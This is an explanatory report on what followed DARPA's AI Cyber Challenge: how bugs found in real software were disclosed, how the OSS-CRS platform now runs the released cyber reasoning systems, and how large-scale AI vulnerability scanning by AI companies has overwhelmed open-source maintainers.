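AI-written patches did worse on harder flaws in a later study by the software company 1Password. About 26% were clean fixes, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. The success rate rose to 65% with good guidance on the flaw and fell to 15.2% with wrong guidance. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 1Password's researchers acknowledge criticism that their cost limits and default tool settings may have hurt the agents' performance.

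### Real bugs and their disclosure

Because the challenges used real software, the systems also found bugs that the organisers had not planted. Sources give three totals:

- DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. The systems patched 11 of the Java bugs and none of those in C, although systemd's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six.
- Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct bugs in ten projects, 12 of them patched.
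- Woeste, who works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), reports 27 issues that engineers reproduced after the contest.

No source reconciles these numbers. DARPA's count was provisional, since more information would follow once disclosure was complete, according to Carney's slides. The difference between 25 and 27 may come from how each group separated related crashes.

The contest also counted any crash that a harness could reach as a vulnerability, whether or not an attacker could gain from it. Zhang and colleagues list only two of the 25 as buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. Many of the others involve Java programs running out of memory or C programs producing a number too large for its type. How much these errors matter depends on how people use the software.

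OpenSSF brought in OSTIF, an organisation that arranges security work for open-source projects, to handle the bugs. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a security company with long experience of fuzzing open-source software. Ada Logics had to reproduce each bug before anyone told the maintainers, because many projects already receive large numbers of poor-quality reports. Woeste reports that it reproduced all 27, working with the seven teams, OpenSSF and the contest's operator, Kudu Dynamics. The group then contacted maintainers privately, and in several cases included a patch written by a CRS. It kept details secret until a fix was out or a standard 90-day period had passed.

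A reproducible bug was not always a security flaw, because each project decides which attacks it tries to resist (its threat model). Apache POI, the Java library for Office files, warns users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents". An exception is an error that interrupts a program, so POI's maintainers do not treat a document that causes one as an attack. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the 27 bugs, but the project had not yet fixed it.

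Maintainers had fixed some of the other bugs before Ada Logics could report them. Woeste thinks the contest's harnesses were the likely reason. The projects had received the harnesses before the careful checking was finished, and ordinary fuzzing with them then found the same bugs. Stenberg wrote in October 2025, more than two months after the final, that he was still waiting for details of some of the scans of curl.

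Woeste does not say how many of the 27 the maintainers accepted as security flaws. She names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. Those six account for only ten of the 25 bugs in Zhang and colleagues' list, and more than half of the 25 are in PDFBox and POI. If Woeste left out projects whose bugs were harmless or already fixed, the number that mattered to maintainers may be closer to ten than to 27. She concludes that a CRS should check a project's documentation and its criteria for security bugs before reporting anything.

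## What became of the systems after they were released?

Four of the seven teams published their systems as open-source software on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners. DARPA said the other three would follow within weeks. All seven were public by early 2026, when Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the code for their paper *OSS-CRS* (2026).

DARPA also promised to release the contest's framework, challenges and telemetry (records of what the systems did during the round). An online archive now contains the competition software, including the scoring code. Kudu Dynamics published SHERPA, a tool that uses LLMs to write fuzzing harnesses. Team Atlanta reused some of the challenges in CRSBench, a set of tests for cyber reasoning systems.

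DARPA and ARPA-H offered the extra $1.4 million to teams that integrated their technology into real software relevant to critical infrastructure. DARPA's announcement did not name any target projects or explain how the agencies would judge the work. Woeste and Diecks both describe what happened after the contest, but neither mentions an award, so it is unclear how much of the money the agencies paid or what they got for it.

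### Why the published code was hard to use

More than six months after the final, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them, according to Chin and colleagues. They work mostly at Georgia Tech, and several belong to Team Atlanta. They attributed the problem to how all seven teams had built their systems.

Each team had written its own software to start programs, pass work between them, rebuild the target after each patch and track spending. Five of the seven used the open-source program LiteLLM to send requests to different models, but each added its own code for budgets. When a model provider or cloud company changes its service, each team has to update its own software, and few have kept doing so. In a May 2026 talk that shares the short title *OSS-CRS* with the paper, Chin called the systems "largely unmaintained". Two of the seven code repositories were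 archived, three showed no activity and two were active.

The systems also depended on a cloud environment that the organisers shut down after the final. It ran on Microsoft Azure and used Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Atlantis was one of the hardest systems to move because it needed more than 20 virtual machines and about 46 terabytes of storage, and it called Azure directly to add machines as it ran.

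The systems were also hard to take apart. If Atlantis had the better fuzzer and Buttercup the better patching agent, combining them would have meant rewriting one to work inside the other system. This also made it hard to learn from the contest, because the scores were for whole systems and nobody could test one team's technique in another team's system.

Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team released standalone versions of their systems, and Shellphish published a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Buttercup can run on a laptop and its developers still maintain it, according to a longform.social summary of OpenSSF's podcast. Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse had no local version.

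### How OSS-CRS runs them

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a platform for running existing cyber reasoning systems (CRSs) on ordinary computers. The platform does not look for bugs itself. It accepts projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, which more than 1,000 open-source projects already use.

To check curl, for example, a user would supply the project and one configuration file. The file lists the CRSs to run and sets the processor cores, memory and LLM budget for each. The user then runs three commands:

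- `prepare` builds the CRS's own tools. They contain nothing specific to curl, so the user can keep them for other projects.
- `build-target` compiles curl in whatever form each CRS needs, for instance with a particular sanitizer.
- `run` starts all the CRSs, which work until they reach a time limit or the user stops them.

Each CRS communicates with the platform through a shared software library called libCRS. In the final, Atlantis sent its PoVs to the competition's server. On OSS-CRS, it sends them with a libCRS command that is the same on a laptop or in a cloud. The library also has commands for checking patches. A helper program keeps a copy of the compiled project, applies the proposed patch and recompiles only what has changed. The CRS can then replay the PoV and run the project's tests. During the contest, all seven teams had built their own software for checking patches.

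The platform also limits spending. All LLM requests pass through one intermediary program, which gives each CRS its own access key, adds up its costs and rejects further requests when its budget runs out. Chin and colleagues warn that a single CRS without a limit can spend more than $1,000 an hour. Fixed budgets also make comparisons fairer, because a system that needs $50 to find a bug is more useful to most projects than one that needs $500.

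Each CRS saves its inputs, PoVs and patches in its own folder, and the platform copies them to a shared folder that the others can read. One team's patching agent can therefore use a crash found by another team's fuzzer without a direct connection between them. If one CRS fails, the rest can continue with what it has already shared. The platform's original version removed only identical files, so two different inputs that exposed the same flaw would have counted as two findings. The special interest group that now oversees the platform has added a mode that groups related crashes and writes a report for the patching systems, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) of 4 May.

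### The first test outside the contest

Chin and colleagues moved the three bug-finding systems in Atlantis to the new platform, which took a little over eight days of one person's work. They left out some parts, including a component that calculates which inputs would reach a given piece of code. That component had caused compatibility problems and produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

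They then ran Atlantis on eight projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost two million lines of code, on a single machine with 32 processor cores. For each project, Atlantis had 16 of those cores, 24 hours and up to $50 of LLM use. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. When the researchers wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six. LLM use cost at most $400 in total, or $40 per bug, not counting the machine or the time people spent reviewing every patch before submitting it.

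The test showed that Atlantis could find real bugs without its old cloud infrastructure. The researchers reported no comparison with ordinary fuzzing on the same eight projects, so the test does not establish how much Atlantis added. They also deferred the question of whether several CRSs together do better than one. They credit Atlantis with the patches, but the only patching system they list on the platform is one they built around Claude Code.

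At first, Atlantis was the only contest system on the platform, and a project needed at least one fuzzing harness before any CRS could examine it. The special interest group has worked on both problems. By 20 April 2026, it had integrated the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems, according to its *Meeting Notes*. The 1 June notes include a proposal for systems that write new harnesses and pass them to the bug finders. The latest notes, from 27 July, describe an option to run a campaign offline, with every component built in advance.

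### OpenSSF as host and go-between

After the contest, OpenSSF set up the Cyber Reasoning Systems Special Interest Group under its AI/ML Security Working Group. The group first met on 6 October 2025, according to OpenSSF's records, and it meets to develop the tools and agree on how to use them responsibly. On 2 April 2026, Diecks announced that OpenSSF would host OSS-CRS, which gives the project a host that no single team controls. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third tool, which Woeste does not name. The transfer of that tool was not complete when she wrote.

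OpenSSF and OSTIF, which had handled the contest's real bugs, also plan to check reports and proposed patches before maintainers see them. Diecks says this will provide "human connectors" between the systems and open-source projects.

Three of the teams have kept finding bugs in real software. Woeste gives these figures:

| Team or tool | Bugs found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
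| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, including 12 in or related to the Linux kernel | not given | not given |

The affected software includes the printing system CUPS, the programming language PHP, and memcached, which many websites use to store data temporarily. The 25 bugs Team Atlanta found probably include the ten from the first test. Maintainers confirmed about two thirds of the bugs from both FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta, which is good evidence that the systems can produce useful reports outside a contest.

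There is much less evidence that maintainers run the systems themselves. Woeste and Diecks credit all of these bugs to teams from the contest, and neither names a project that has made a CRS part of its regular development. In April 2026 the special interest group still listed deploying the systems to find and patch real bugs as future work. It was also waiting for a cloud account from Georgia Tech before it could adapt OSS-CRS to run on remote machines.

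### AI companies find more bugs than people can check

While the group was making the contest systems usable, AI companies began to search open-source software on a much larger scale. Anthropic, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, and Anthropic described its human capacity as the bottleneck. By 2 November the numbers had grown, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains:

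| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that no one has checked yet. The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside review. The other 1,862 had gone through the firms first. The firms had judged about 4,100 more findings to be real, but Anthropic had not reported those by that route.

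About one in eight of the bugs Anthropic reported had a patch, compared with more than half of FuzzingBrain's. This does not prove that FuzzingBrain's reports were better, because a team with 62 bugs can spend more time on each one, and maintainers may still be working on many of Anthropic's newer reports.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a run in which the company's system found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. The flaws let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw. In the AIxCC final, Theori had spent roughly $1,600 per correct patch, mostly for flaws that the organisers had planted. The two figures cover different costs and different kinds of flaw, but they suggest that work on the scale of the whole contest is now routine for a leading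 laboratory.

Maintainers have had to handle the resulting bug reports. A popular project used to receive two or three a week, but some now get hundreds at once, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Many early AI-written reports were worthless, and Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026 because of them. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that, according to Robinson, this changed in the spring of 2026, when stronger models began to produce large numbers of genuine findings. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that their security inbox now received roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine.

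Accurate bug reports can still waste maintainers' time. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same bugs. In July a developer wrote on an Openwall (2026) mailing list that the bugs were real but mostly of little practical use to an attacker, and that the people with the skills to judge them were already busy. Even so, the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026).

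### Are elaborate systems still needed?

There is a good case that stronger models have made much of the machinery built for the contest unnecessary. Anthropic says the best results on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. A guide from OpenSSF (2026), which Wheeler introduced in October, advises developers to start by giving a reasonably good model a short prompt and a hint about where to look. Wheeler writes that more sophisticated set-ups can find more vulnerabilities but aren't needed to begin.

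The special interest group has seen the same problem in its own work. The *Meeting Notes* of 13 July record a member's list of what OSS-CRS lacked, made after a bug-finding campaign both with and without the platform. Security researchers often look for one kind of mistake across many projects. A general AI agent can choose its targets, apply what it learned in one project to the next and resume an interrupted search, but OSS-CRS could do none of these. The platform's first patching system and the example harness writer already use a general agent, Claude Code.

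The opposing case starts from the fact that finding bugs is no longer the slow part. A CRS was designed to reproduce each crash, remove duplicates and test a patch, and these jobs now take up much of the reviewers' time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI's Linux system, much like a CRS, has separate stages for discovery, validation and patching. Wheeler recommends separating discovery from validation because an agent that does both together often dismisses real vulnerabilities.

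This second argument is stronger for the checking software than for the original systems. Better models can replace many specialised methods of searching for bugs, but each reported bug and proposed fix still has to be tested. OSS-CRS keeps the parts that run these tests and lets users change the underlying model.

Even so, the contest's methods can automate only some of the checking. They work best when a flaw makes a program crash or triggers a sanitizer. Anthropic's published findings include a flaw that let attackers bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a messaging program. Such a flaw may cause no error, so a standard fuzzing harness would probably miss it. A reproducible crash also doesn't show whether the bug matters, and a patch that passes every test may still be wrong.

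The AI companies still pay people to make those decisions. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, engineers from Trail of Bits, the contest's runner-up, review every security issue by hand before a maintainer receives it. They reproduce the evidence, check it against the project's own rules on what counts as a vulnerability, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) avoids the delay by sending findings to projects without human review. It is optional, and Anthropic recommends it only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.
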